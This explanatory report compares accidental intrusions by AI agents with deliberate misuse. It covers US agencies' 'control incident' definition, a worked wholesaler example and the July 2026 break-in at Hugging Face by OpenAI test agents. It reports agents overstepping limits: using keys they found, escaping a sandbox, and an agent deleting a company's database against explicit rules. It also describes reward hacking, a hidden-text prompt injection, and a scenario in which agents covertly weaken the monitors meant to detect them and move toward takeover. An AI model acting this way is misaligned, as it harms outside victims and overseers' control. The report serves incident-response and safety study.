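# Accidental cyber incidents by AI agents and deliberate misuse by people: how the two threats differ

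## What separates an accident from an attack when an AI agent breaks in

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run code, browse the web, log in to accounts, and work towards a goal over many steps with little human help. Agents write and repair programs, book travel and process paperwork. The same abilities let them enter computer systems without permission. In 2026, criminals and state-backed groups used agents to attack victims they had chosen. Other agents broke into outside systems that year while working on something else, though nobody had told them to attack anyone. In July, for example, agents being tested at OpenAI got into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

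Whether an AI agent's intrusion is an attack or an accident, the result for the system's owner is the same, because an outsider got in without permission. In an attack, or deliberate misuse, a person directs the agent to do harm that the person intends. An intrusion is accidental only in the sense that no human intended it. The agent may still have worked its way into a server through a dozen well-chosen steps, each of which served its task.

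An agent's developer is the company that trained the model. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and sets its task. Sometimes one firm is both, for instance when a developer tests its own model.

### What a threat model contains

Security specialists plan around a threat model, a description of who or what may cause harm and where someone can stop it. A usable threat model answers seven questions: where the threat comes from, what its goal is, how it comes to hit one target rather than another, what it can do, what it can access at the start, what makes it stop, and who can stop it.

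Whether a break-in is an accident or an attack affects where defenders should direct their effort. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) plan separately for malicious users and for bad behaviour by the AI system itself. To model misuse, they ask what the system can do, what kinds of people might exploit it and what those people would do with it. They then try to keep such people from using the dangerous capabilities. They compare a system that works against its developer's wishes to an untrusted insider, a term from computer security for someone who already has access and so can't be stopped by measures that only keep outsiders out.

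Misuse safeguards are measures against harmful users, such as trained refusals, classifiers that block requests, checks on customers, and account bans. Containment limits what an agent can reach and do, whatever the agent tries. A familiar form is the sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off from other systems.

### The US government's definition of a control incident

In October 2026, three US agencies gave the accidental kind of incident an official definition. They were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect civilian networks, and an intelligence service, the National Security Agency (NSA). Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) calls it an "SI control incident".

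Federal agencies use "SI", short for "super intelligence", to mean what they used to call artificial intelligence, whereas in older literature a superintelligence is a machine far beyond any human mind. The change follows an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directed federal bodies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". A week earlier, he had complained that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What’s In A Name?* (2026) that the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one for now. The order gave the president's science adviser until late November 2026 to propose a new definition, which only Congress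 could enact. The existing definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that humans set, which presumably includes spam filters.

A control incident is an event in which one or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and, in doing so, breach limits the operator set to define the task or to preserve human oversight of it. These limits may be explicit or implicit, so the operator need not have foreseen and forbidden each action. Only the operator's limits count, not the victim's. The agencies have not yet set a threshold for "significant", and they list severity scoring among the work still to do. An event can be a control incident even if it harms no outside party. If someone stops the agent just before it breaches a limit, the agencies call the event a near-miss.

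The most important word is "uninstructed", which means that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take the action. An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in something it will read (prompt injection) or by planting a secret trigger in the model itself (a backdoor). According to a footnote, the agencies count a hijacked agent's actions as instructed, so those actions are "not treated as the primary cause" of a control incident. Lawyers at Epstein Becker Green, writing in the National Law Review, reduce the test to whether the agent itself departed from its mandate. In-Q-Tel, an investor that serves the US intelligence agencies, made a similar distinction in 2021. The slides in its *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) classify backdoors and poisoned training data as intentional, and unauthorised decisions by the system as unintentional.

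A second footnote distinguishes control incidents from cybersecurity incidents. Under US law, a cybersecurity incident is an event that, without lawful authority, endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system, or that violates the law or security rules. In a cybersecurity incident, a system or its information is the target, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source. An agent that breaks into a stranger's server on its own initiative causes both. If it instead makes an unauthorised payment or moves machinery it should have left alone, without hacking anything, it causes only a control incident. A thief who uses a stolen password causes only a cybersecurity incident, since no AI is involved.

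The document is voluntary. The agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but say it may also apply to those that deploy such agents.

### One break-in, four causes

Suppose a wholesaler's AI agent logs in to a supplier's customer portal every night, downloads the statements and checks them against the wholesaler's payments. One night the password has expired. By morning the agent has used a valid key to enter the supplier's file server and has copied a folder. The supplier's staff find only an unfamiliar machine in their logs, a working key and a copied folder. Investigators then have to work out which system carried out the intrusion, who ran it and whether anyone intended it, a process called attribution.

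The wholesaler's finance manager wanted to know what the supplier charges its other customers, so she ordered the agent to break into the supplier's server. This is deliberate misuse. Because the operator directed the action, there is no control incident, although the supplier certainly has a cybersecurity incident. (Professional attackers have better tools, including what CISA calls agentic offensive frameworks, software in which language-model agents automate stages of an intrusion.) This case is easy to classify only because the order was explicit. If the manager had typed "get me those statements, whatever it takes", she would have specified the result and left the method to the agent. The agencies ask whether anyone directed the action, and on that wording the break-in looks uninstructed. Their text doesn't settle whether the agent breached even an implicit limit when she had just told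 it to do whatever it took.

An agent can also break in without anyone asking it to. It meets the expired password, searches the wholesaler's shared drive for another way in, finds a key that one of the supplier's technicians once pasted into an email, and uses it. The agent's instructions contained no rule about other companies' keys, but any human clerk would have understood that being asked to fetch statements from the portal didn't include permission to use one. This is a control incident because the agent broke an implicit limit, and for the supplier it is also a cybersecurity incident. An opinion piece in Eurasia Review, *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, describes the pattern as an approved objective pursued by an unapproved route, and notes that permission to use a tool is not permission for every use of it. In reward hacking, which is closely related, people also set the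 goal but not the route, and the system gets a high score by exploiting how someone marks the task instead of doing it.

A hijacked agent is harder to classify. A fraudster sends the wholesaler an invoice with a line of white text on a white background, which a person can't see but the agent reads. In that line, the fraudster claims that the portal has moved, gives an address and a key, and asks for a copy of the folder. The agent complies because a language model cannot reliably distinguish the contents of a document from its operator's orders. Judged by human intent, this is an attack. Under the agencies' footnote, it is also not a control incident, because the instruction came from an adversarial source.

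From the wholesaler's side, however, this looks just like the case of the found key. Its agent did something that nobody in the building asked for, and its staff have the same urgent work to do. The usual definitions of misuse don't fit well either. Shah and colleagues define misuse by a user who instructs the system to do harm, and here the user is one of the victims. The instruction can also be partial. The hidden line may have said only that the statements were now on the file server, and the agent may have gone looking for a key by itself. In that case, the fraudster only nudged the agent, which broke in without being told to. Identifying the "primary cause" would seem to require weighing the two contributions, but the agencies don't explain how.

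An executive of the security company Mitiga complains, in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, that leaving out hijacked agents creates a blind spot for companies that could become victims. A security vendor has an interest in saying so, but the complaint is fair from the supplier's side, since the distinction doesn't help it after a break-in. The agencies probably excluded hijacked agents because security teams already plan for adversaries like those who plant instructions, and the agencies wanted to isolate what was new.

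In the last version, the wholesaler's engineers are testing the agent before they trust it. They tell it that it is in a sandbox, that the supplier's server is a mock-up and that it may try anything. But somebody has mistyped an address, and the server is real. No human wanted the supplier harmed, so the intrusion is accidental. Whether it is also a control incident depends on what the engineers asked for. If they told the agent to break into the server, its operator directed the action, so the definition, read literally, doesn't cover it, even though the engineers meant it as an exercise. If they only set the agent a task and it chose to break in, the action was uninstructed. It also went beyond the intended scope, because real companies were never part of the test, although the engineers had assured the agent that there were none to avoid.

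The agencies' examples of control incidents include an agent that exploits a weakness or misconfiguration caused by human error, so an engineer's mistake doesn't by itself take an event out of the category. It also matters what the agent saw along the way. If it came across real customers' names and live payments and carried on, the case is closer to that of the found key, but if everything looked like a mock-up, the fault is the engineers'. In a very similar case, according to the TechRadar article, a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left Anthropic's test machines connected to the live internet while the models' instructions described an offline simulation.

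A single operation can also involve both misuse and accident. Suppose a criminal uses an agent to attack a company, and the agent, looking for a way in, also breaks into the systems of the company's accountants. The attack on the company is misuse. Read literally, the agencies' definition makes the break-in at the accountants a control incident with the criminal as its operator, provided the criminal had set even a tacit limit on where the agent should go.

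### Accident, misuse and structure

By 2019, analysts commonly sorted the risks of AI into misuse and accidents, according to *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), which disagrees with this division. Misuse meant that people used AI unethically, most clearly when they did so with malice. An accident meant harm from a system that behaved in ways nobody intended, and the standard example was a self-driving car that misunderstands its surroundings and crashes. The agent that used the found key is an odd accident compared with that example, because it got in by being good at getting past obstacles, not by misreading the server or the key.

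Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that sorting risks into accidents and misuse focuses attention on the last step in a causal chain. People who think about misuse want to change a malicious individual's motives, incentives or access, while people who think about accidents want a more patient, competent or cautious engineer. Sometimes changing any one person's behaviour would hardly change the risk, because the same pressures would lead someone else in that situation to act the same way. They called this view the structural perspective.

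Their example was the death of a pedestrian struck by an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the emergency brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They felt pressed at the time to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. The mistyped address in the wholesaler's test can be examined in the same way. One engineer made the slip, but a firm in a hurry may have dropped the check that would have caught it. Structure in this sense is an earlier cause of both accidents and attacks, not a further type of break-in.

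The word "accident" can also sound like an excuse. Readers argued about this under a LessWrong forum post, *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe). One commenter read the post as saying that disasters caused by negligence are not accidents and belong somewhere between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, though he granted that when products aren't involved, the word does suggest that nobody is at fault. Since AI agents are products, Shah's usage seems safer for them. An accidental intrusion is then one that no person intended, whether or not someone was careless.

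Later writers divided the accident category. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sorts risks by who or what is primarily responsible, and lists misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals other than the ones people intended, as a separate category alongside misuse. Shah and colleagues sort risks by which actor, if any, has bad intent. That actor is the user in misuse and the AI system in misalignment, where the system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. In what they call a mistake, the system doesn't know that harm will follow. Under this scheme, the finance manager's order is misuse, and the found key is misalignment. The false simulation is closest to a mistake, although Shah and colleagues had in mind a short sequence of outputs, and a break-in usually takes many.

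The word "knowingly" is hard to apply. Shah and colleagues say they use it very broadly, to cover a learned "instinct" and even a model that training has led to regard some harmful act as good. Someone would still have to establish what the invoice agent had grounds to know about the key. NIST, NSA and CISA avoid that problem by asking only where the instruction came from, which an investigator with good logs can often check. But in the false simulation, their test ignores what the agent knew, which is what one would want to find out.

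Sorting by intent also shows that the remedies for accidents and attacks can conflict. An agent that did exactly what its operator wanted would not use the key it found, but it would also carry out the finance manager's order. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current techniques for alignment, which means making an AI system's goals match people's, plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they think techniques without this side effect are possible in principle. They are writing about future systems with general intelligence, but an agent that does the accounts already shows the same trade-off.

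The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent survey, had advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations. It divides the field more coarsely, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and places cyberattacks under malicious use. It splits malfunctions into reliability problems, such as invented facts, faulty code and misleading advice, and loss of control, which covers only AI systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it.

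The case of the found key fits neither of the survey's two headings very well. The agent was too competent to count as unreliable in the ordinary way, and the wholesaler can switch it off within a minute, so nobody has lost control in that drastic sense. The closest match in the survey is a warning that agents' autonomy makes it harder for people to step in before a failure does harm. Bengio and colleagues drew on evidence published before December 2025, ahead of the year's break-ins. Many of the cases that fall between their two headings are control incidents.

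NIST may yet divide incidents differently. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that it is considering a two-part revision of its main incident-response guide, with one part for cybersecurity incidents that involve AI systems and possibly another for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. The second part would cover both the finance manager's order and the found key, because both do harm through a system that may be technically secure.

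### The two threat models, part by part

Almost all of the seven questions have different answers for accidental and deliberate intrusions. A hijacked agent combines features of both, because the attacker supplies the goal and the operator has already supplied the access. Who can stop a misuser also depends on where the model runs. A developer cannot recall a model's files after publishing them for anyone to download, and Bengio and colleagues note that users can then remove the safeguards more easily and work where nobody monitors them.

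| Part of the threat model | Accidental intrusion | Deliberate misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Source | An agent whose operator wanted something else | A person who directs an AI system |
| Goal | The assigned task, or a high score on it; the break-in is a means | Harm that the person intends, or a gain that requires it |
| Choice of target | Whatever stands between the agent and its task, or lies within reach | A person picks the victim, or sets the rule by which software picks |
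| Abilities | Those of the model and of the tools that the operator gave it | Those of the model, plus the person's own skill, money and other tools |
| Access at the start | An insider's: working accounts, a network connection, perhaps a stray key | Usually an outsider's: the attacker must find or steal a way in |
| What makes it stop | The task ends, time or computing budget runs out, or someone halts the run | The person succeeds, gives up, or loses access to the tools |
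| Who can stop it | The operator and the developer, who both want to, mainly through containment | The developer, through misuse safeguards, if it hosts the model; the victim's defenders; the police. The operator is the attacker |
| Under the October 2026 definition | A control incident if the agent breached its operator's limits; also a cybersecurity incident | A cybersecurity incident only |

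## Three views of how much the difference matters

People disagree about whether the difference between an accident and an attack should change what anyone does. Some officials and AI-safety researchers treat actions that an AI agent takes without instruction as a new kind of incident that needs its own rules. Many security practitioners reply that a company defending its servers faces the same threat whether the cause is an accident or an attack. Some regulators and analysts hold a person responsible in every case and regard talk of "rogue AI" as an excuse. Few people who hold these views have spelled out their premises, and some of the premises are better supported than others.

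### Uninstructed action is a new kind of incident

At its strongest, the argument for a separate category has four premises:

1. Punishment cannot deter an agent. A criminal may weigh the risk of prison, but an agent has no money or liberty to lose.
2. The operator wants to prevent the harm. It will help to stop the agent, hand over its records and warn the victim, which an attacker would never do.
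3. Copies of one model tend to fail in the same way, so one incident suggests that others are under way or will follow.
4. Part of the cause lies in the model's training, where neither the victim's defences nor the police can reach it.

If these premises are true, methods designed for human intruders leave out much of what responders need, and actions that AI agents take without instructions should have their own definition, investigations and repairs.

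The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA is the official statement of this position, and its advice depends heavily on the last three premises. Lawyers at Epstein Becker Green summarise it in *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, published in The National Law Review. By their summary, an operator should shut down the runs that went wrong, pause similar agents, and check those agents for involvement or for the same failure. Pausing similar agents has no equivalent when the intruder is a person.

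The agencies also want developers to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and to practise "training-safe recovery". This means that if an incident happens during training, the repair should neither reinforce the behaviour that led to it nor make later misbehaviour harder to detect. Presumably the agencies worry that penalising an agent whenever a monitor catches it may teach the agent to avoid the monitor.

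Before the incidents of 2026, Somani, Friedman and colleagues had already called loss of control a specific class of risk in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), and had argued for emergency protocols to address it. They meant a general-purpose AI that human oversight fails to constrain, with potentially catastrophic consequences. The agencies' definition also covers much smaller events.

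Ajeya Cotra connects the small events to the catastrophic ones. She took part in the independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI. In late August 2026, speaking only for herself, she called the attack a major warning shot. About 700 agents had worked together against Hugging Face, while the typical publicly known reward hack of six months earlier had involved one agent editing a test or reading an answer file. Compared with those earlier cases, she wrote, the attack felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover, which would begin inside the AI company.

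Her scenario starts with a rogue deployment, in which agents keep running covertly inside the company. They could weaken the systems meant to detect them and recruit newer, more capable models. Meanwhile, the company would hand over more of its work to them, and governments and armed forces might come to depend on its products. Cotra thought agents would probably be capable of a rogue deployment within six months, which is a much weaker claim than predicting a takeover in that time. She also pointed out that the July agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer. Agents trying to fool human investigators might leave much less evidence, so the next warning might be less clear.

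"More than halfway" is an impression, since nobody can measure the distance, and each later step in the scenario needs its own argument. But Cotra's reasoning shows why the source of an action can matter even when the damage is identical. A break-in ordered by a criminal is mainly evidence about the criminal, while one that nobody ordered is evidence about the model, and the developer will probably train the next model in much the same way.

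India's national cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, also treats accidents and attacks separately. Its advisory of 15 October 2026 covers both under the title "Unauthorized Access by Agents under Evaluation and Misuse of Open-Source Agentic AI Tools", according to Financial Express' *How rogue AI agents accessed Indian business records*. CERT-In learned of the accidents from AI companies, whose models had accessed live systems of Indian organisations during research and evaluation on the internet. The models read business records, some confidential or personal, and "exceeded the authorization of their assigned tasks", according to the advisory as quoted in NDTV's *AI Agents Accessed Indian Firms' Data Without Permission, Government Says*. CERT-In found the attacks through its own threat hunting. Criminals were using freely available offensive frameworks, of the kind CISA has also warned about,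 in a campaign to make money.

How the two categories came to light supports the premise about operators. According to ETV Bharat's *CERT-In Warns of AI Agents Accessing Indian Firms' Systems, Confidential Data* (2026), none of the organisations that the companies' agents entered noticed the access, and they learned of it only because the operators reviewed their own records and disclosed it. The evidence for the premise about copies is weaker. In separate operations, agents under evaluation recovered and reused credentials that earlier runs had already found. Shared habits would explain this, but the credentials may also have been easy for anyone to find.

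The premise about training is the weakest. According to TechRadar, Anthropic mainly blamed its own incidents on operational failures and faults in the surrounding software. If that is right, better engineering around the model would have prevented them. A Eurasia Review opinion piece makes the more modest argument that different causes may call for different investigations even when the results look alike. That is enough to justify a separate category for investigators, whether or not the cause lies in training.

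### For the defender there is one threat

Security practitioners start from the victim's position. Their argument also has four premises:

1. Accidental and deliberate intruders exploit the same weaknesses.
2. Once inside, they follow the same path through the network.
3. The victim cannot see intent while the intrusion is going on.
4. A defence that depends on knowing the intent is therefore no use at the moment when the victim needs it.

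They therefore conclude that a company should fix the weaknesses, limit what any stolen key can open, watch for unusual access, and consider motive later.

The CERT-In advisory that separates the two categories also provides the best evidence for the opening premise. Conventional security lapses were at the root of every recent agent-driven incident the agency had observed, according to The New Indian Express' *AI agents access confidential data, India's cybersecurity agency issues 'critical' alert*. Developers had left keys in public code, and some test interfaces had been forgotten while still open to the internet. Cloud accounts had more permissions than they needed, and some administrators' pages had weak passwords or no second login step. The agency found nothing new about these gaps, but it thinks AI agents find them faster, more thoroughly and on a larger scale than human attackers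 do.

CERT-In could only study incidents that companies disclosed or that its own staff found, so "every" covers only those incidents. The Hugging Face attack also relied on previously unknown flaws, which a company can't fix in advance. Its later steps were ordinary, though. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* lists credential theft, movement between internal systems and the abuse of privileged accounts, and calls the techniques largely familiar from attacks by people. Unusually, the agents selected and combined the steps by themselves over a long operation.

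Cynet's *When the Agent Becomes the Attacker* (2026) argues most directly that it hardly matters whether the intruder at Hugging Face is called an attacker, an autonomous agent or a failed experiment, because "The attack path exists either way." The article rejects the idea that AI is "some entirely new category of security problem". It describes an experiment with llms.txt files, which companies publish to help AI agents navigate their websites. Researchers scanned more than 6,200 live domains and found 120 references to code packages or domains that the companies had never registered. The researchers registered the names and put test packages there. Within an hour, a coding agent at a Fortune 500 company had installed one, and dozens more installations followed over the next weeks.

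Those references were mistakes in the companies' own documentation, not something a criminal had planted, but a criminal could have claimed the names as easily as the researchers did. The same mistake could therefore lead to an accident or an attack, and correcting it would prevent both. The experiment supports the argument better than the Hugging Face case does, because in that case OpenAI's agents had to break out of a test before they could reach anyone.

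Some evidence also supports the claim that victims can't see intent. Cynet notes that when Hugging Face first described the intrusion, nobody knew whose model was responsible. Part of the difficulty, according to Eurasia Review's *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else*, is that many systems admit anyone with a valid access token (a string of characters that works like a key), including someone who stole it. The article adds that even if a company bans AI from every employee's computer, an agent run by someone else on another continent could still read the company's records.

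Cynet sells a security platform and Recorded Future sells threat intelligence, so both profit if customers believe they need protection whatever the cause of an intrusion. CERT-In sells nothing, so its list of ordinary lapses carries more weight than the vendors' conclusions.

The research firm Forrester, which promotes its own framework, takes the opposite view of the Hugging Face case, saying that "the intent matters more than the techniques used." By intent it means the agents' goal, which was to do well on a test. Its analysts argue that a security design that assumes benign intent will miss agents that pursue an authorised goal by unauthorised means.

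Forrester is mostly addressing companies that run agents, which know what task they set, while a victim usually doesn't. The practitioners' argument therefore still holds for victims in the first hours of an intrusion, but it doesn't cover operators. Even for the victim, intent starts to matter once the intruder is out. A criminal who copied customer records may sell them or demand a ransom, while an AI company whose agent read them by mistake can say what it took and delete its copy. In both cases, CERT-In still advises treating the environment as compromised until a forensic investigation has cleared it.

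### A person is always responsible

On this view, the chain of causes never begins with the software. The premises are:

1. An agent can act only through access that people gave it or failed to deny it.
2. Before every accidental intrusion, someone chose the task, decided which safeguards to remove, and left some route to the outside open.
3. Whoever made those choices could foresee that the agent might make use of them.
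4. People who can blame the software will take less care.

Regulators and courts should therefore ask who made the choices and disregard the defense that the AI acted on its own.

Andrew Ferguson chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, he promised to "resist this anthropomorphizing of these tools" for as long as he is chairman, according to CNA's *FTC chair suggests AI developers should be liable for conduct of agents*. He objected to descriptions of agents that "break loose" with "wills and desires of their own". "If someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it," he said, nobody would ask what to do about the tool. He also said that AI companies had sometimes described their systems as acting beyond human control, and that later reviews of the audit trails (records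 of what a system did and on whose orders) had shown that the systems were carrying out instructions.

That claim seems to contradict CERT-In and the three US agencies, which all describe agents that exceeded their instructions. Much of the conflict comes from two different senses of "instruction". OpenAI told its agents to solve a hacking test, so in Ferguson's sense they were doing what somebody told them to do. Nobody told them to enter Hugging Face, so in the agencies' sense they acted without instructions. An audit trail can show that both descriptions are accurate, but not which one should matter.

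Sometimes, though, an agent does what its instructions forbid. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a case at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms. In late April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to fix a credential problem. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume, which erased the company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. The agent broke explicit safety rules that PocketOS had given it, but the token allowed the deletion and the cloud platform did not require confirmation.

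Ferguson's factual claim is wrong for PocketOS, since the agent was acting against instructions. His conclusion may still hold, because the agent's power to delete anything came from people. Brinsa, a consultant, separates instructions from access for this reason, and argues that access usually determines how much damage is possible. The Hugging Face case is harder to reconcile with Ferguson's conclusion. OpenAI had left those agents only a narrow connection to a service that supplied software packages, and they got access to the internet through a flaw that OpenAI didn't know about.

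Analysts who call that case a governance failure say the narrow connection was enough to make OpenAI responsible. Recorded Future grants that removing the models' usual safeguards may have been necessary to measure their full abilities, but says OpenAI should then have relied more on other controls, such as strict network isolation, separate credentials, live monitoring, and a way to stop the run when an agent crossed a boundary. Forrester observes that OpenAI treated the sandbox as reliable while pushing the models to defeat obstacles.

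Werner, who works for the security vendor Trend Micro, is blunter in *When the attacker has no human left to catch*. He says it is technically true that the AI acted on its own, but irrelevant to who is responsible. A bank couldn't use that defence if its fraud-detection software froze every customer's account overnight. He holds the organisation responsible for three decisions: building a system capable of autonomous action, testing it with reduced constraints, and failing to contain it. But failing to contain it is hardly a decision, since a firm can take reasonable precautions and still fail. A court would want to know whether the precautions were reasonable.

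The argument therefore depends mostly on foreseeability. A developer can foresee that some unknown flaw exists and that an agent trained to find flaws may find it, even if the developer can't foresee which flaw. NIST, NSA and CISA now tell operators to design their controls assuming that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". An operator that ignores such published advice will struggle to claim it was surprised, a claim that was more plausible before July 2026.

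The phrase "a person" also doesn't specify which person. CNA took Ferguson to mean the developers who instruct agents, while Bolt (2026), in *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI*, took him to mean human operators. At PocketOS, one company had trained the model, another had built the coding agent, a cloud provider had issued a token with broad permissions, and PocketOS had run the agent where it could reach that token. Brinsa divides such cases into three layers: the developer sets the agent's default behaviour, the deployer supplies credentials and limits, and the user makes the immediate request. Harm often results from how these layers combine rather than from a single prompt.

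In September 2024, as a commissioner, Ferguson dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake consumer reviews. As Brinsa reads the dissent, the maker of a product with lawful and unlawful uses should be liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will break the law with it. That principle protects many developers when a criminal misuses their model, but it gives much less protection to a company whose own agent breaks into a stranger's server during a test the company is running. So even if some person is responsible in every case, identifying that person requires knowing whether the break-in was an accident or an attack.

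### What the three views have in common

Much of the disagreement arises because the parties to an incident have different concerns, as in the case of the wholesaler's agent that found a supplier's key in an old email. The agent's developer needs to know why it treated the key as fair to use, and whether other copies would do the same. The supplier needs to cancel the key and stop its technicians from emailing keys. A court would ask who let the agent search the whole shared drive. A sensible response to the break-in would address all of these concerns.

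People who hold one of these views often accept the premises of the others. The agencies that defined "control incident" say operators have a duty to state the task's limits clearly, give agents only the access the task needs, and restrict their network connections to an approved list. Calling an action "uninstructed" describes where it came from but does not excuse anyone. Recorded Future holds both that the techniques are familiar and that operators are accountable, and it concludes that the Hugging Face case was neither an act of human-like malice nor a harmless laboratory accident. Eurasia Review similarly reads the CERT-In advisory as describing two categories that raise different questions of intent and accountability but have the same consequence for the victim.

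The views conflict when their holders claim that nothing else matters. A vendor who denies that anything is new must explain why anyone would need to pause similar agents or repair a model's training. Anyone who accepts Ferguson's suggestion that every system was only following orders must explain what happened at PocketOS. Anyone who wants a separate category must show that it changes what responders do, because otherwise it would mostly give companies a gentler word for a breach.

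### The questions in dispute

Each view implies predictions that investigators, security teams and courts can check, though not everyone who holds a view has stated all of its predictions.

| Question | If uninstructed action is a new kind of incident | If the defender faces one threat | If a person is always responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Similar unwanted aims recur in copies of a model, and under different operators | Motive makes little difference to what an intruder touches | The aim leads back to a goal or a reward that somebody set |
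| Human direction | The records show no order for the decisive steps | More or less direction changes the pace of an intrusion but not its path | A human choice about task, access or safeguards precedes each decisive step |
| Attribution | Investigators need the operator's records of the agent's reasoning and actions | The victim cannot establish intent in time to act on it | Identifying the responsible organisation matters more than explaining the agent |
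| Defence | Containment and changes to training prevent accidents that misuse safeguards miss | The same repairs at the victim's end stop both kinds of intruder | Operators contain their agents better when carelessness costs them money |
| Liability | Laws that require a guilty mind leave a gap | The answer has little effect on how a victim should defend itself | Existing law can reach whoever made the choices |
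| Reporting | Reports must explain the agent's behaviour, and near-misses count | Victims need to know what the intruder reached, whatever the cause | Reports must identify who authorised what |
| Scale | Accidents come in clusters, because copies share faults | Both kinds grow with the number of exposed weaknesses | Accidents become rarer once regulators penalise carelessness, while misuse continues |

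Sources already disagree about the agents' motive in the best-known case. Recorded Future, following OpenAI's account, says that the agents entered Hugging Face to get the solutions to their test, whereas Cotra concluded that most of them were looking for information about the program that scored it. Either aim could arise from the way OpenAI set up and rewarded the task. Training would be a more likely cause if agents showed the same aim under other operators and kinds of scoring, and a less likely one if the behaviour disappeared as soon as someone fixed the test.

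If the operator kept good records, it should be easiest to settle whether humans directed the decisive steps, but people first have to agree on what counts as an order. The PocketOS case is more useful here than the Hugging Face case because an explicit rule prohibited what the agent did, so nobody has to guess at an implicit limit.

The claim that victims can't recognise intent would be wrong if their own logs reliably showed it. According to Forrester, Hugging Face recognised from the massive scale of the activity and the kind of decisions behind it that an AI agent was at work. But a criminal's agent could produce the same pattern.

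When planning defences, it is useful to ask which control would have stopped each incident. Cancelling exposed keys would have protected the Indian companies from both accidental and deliberate intruders, which supports the practitioners' view. But CERT-In also gave AI developers separate advice to block every outbound connection that a task doesn't strictly need, and to do so in the network itself instead of relying on instructions to the model. Criminals won't follow this advice, and patching by potential victims is no substitute for it.

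Ferguson's view is boldest and least tested on liability. He said the US should use the legal tools it already has, and suggested that the FTC's power over companies that fail to disclose data breaches could extend to AI developers. Brinsa replies that "None of this is law yet", since no rule, statute or court decision supports it. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, thinks consumer-protection law covers the actions of autonomous agents but criminal hacking law may not. If he is right, existing law covers part of the problem and the new-category view is correct about the rest.

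The views also differ on what an incident report should contain. The US agencies ask companies that report voluntarily to focus on the unsanctioned actions, why they happened, and which systems were affected. This information helps other developers look for the same fault. But if an agent has read a company's files, that company first needs to know which files the agent read and which key opened them.

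The disagreement about scale is partly about what to count. CERT-In found that agents in the criminal campaign had cut the time between first access and final impact from days to a few hours, and that attackers returned within days, on a larger scale, to victims who had only partly fixed their systems. Accidents would grow differently if copies of a model share faults, with long quiet periods followed by many cases at once. Cotra's forecast is the only one of these predictions with a date. Its six-month period ends at the end of February 2027, although a covert deployment that worked as she fears would be hard for anyone outside the company to detect.

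## Why OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best evidence so far of why an AI agent might break into a stranger's systems, because OpenAI kept the agents' chains of thought, the text in which this kind of language model writes out its reasoning before it acts. Two reports published on 26 August 2026 draw on those texts: OpenAI's own technical report, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, written by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research.

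Statements that an agent "wanted" or "believed" something describe what its notes contained. Such notes can be incomplete or misleading about what drove an action, but investigators of burglaries by people rarely have evidence as good.

### A hacking test with impossible tasks

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a known weakness in software into a working attack. Each task names a target program and one vulnerability in it. The agent proves it got in by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data that the target protects. According to METR, agents were instructed to use only the named vulnerability and warned that they would fail if they got in any other way.

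OpenAI runs tests like this to learn how dangerous a model could be before deciding what safeguards it needs. The results would be useless if the model refused to try, so OpenAI switched off the classifiers that normally block risky hacking requests. The agents also ran without the standing instructions and automatic reviewer that OpenAI uses in its commercial products. OpenAI relied instead on isolating each agent in a sandbox with no direct internet connection, although the agent could fetch software packages from a store inside OpenAI's network.

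The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks have no solution because the target can't be exploited through the named vulnerability. They included these tasks unintentionally, since it is often hard to tell in advance whether a vulnerability is exploitable. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model.

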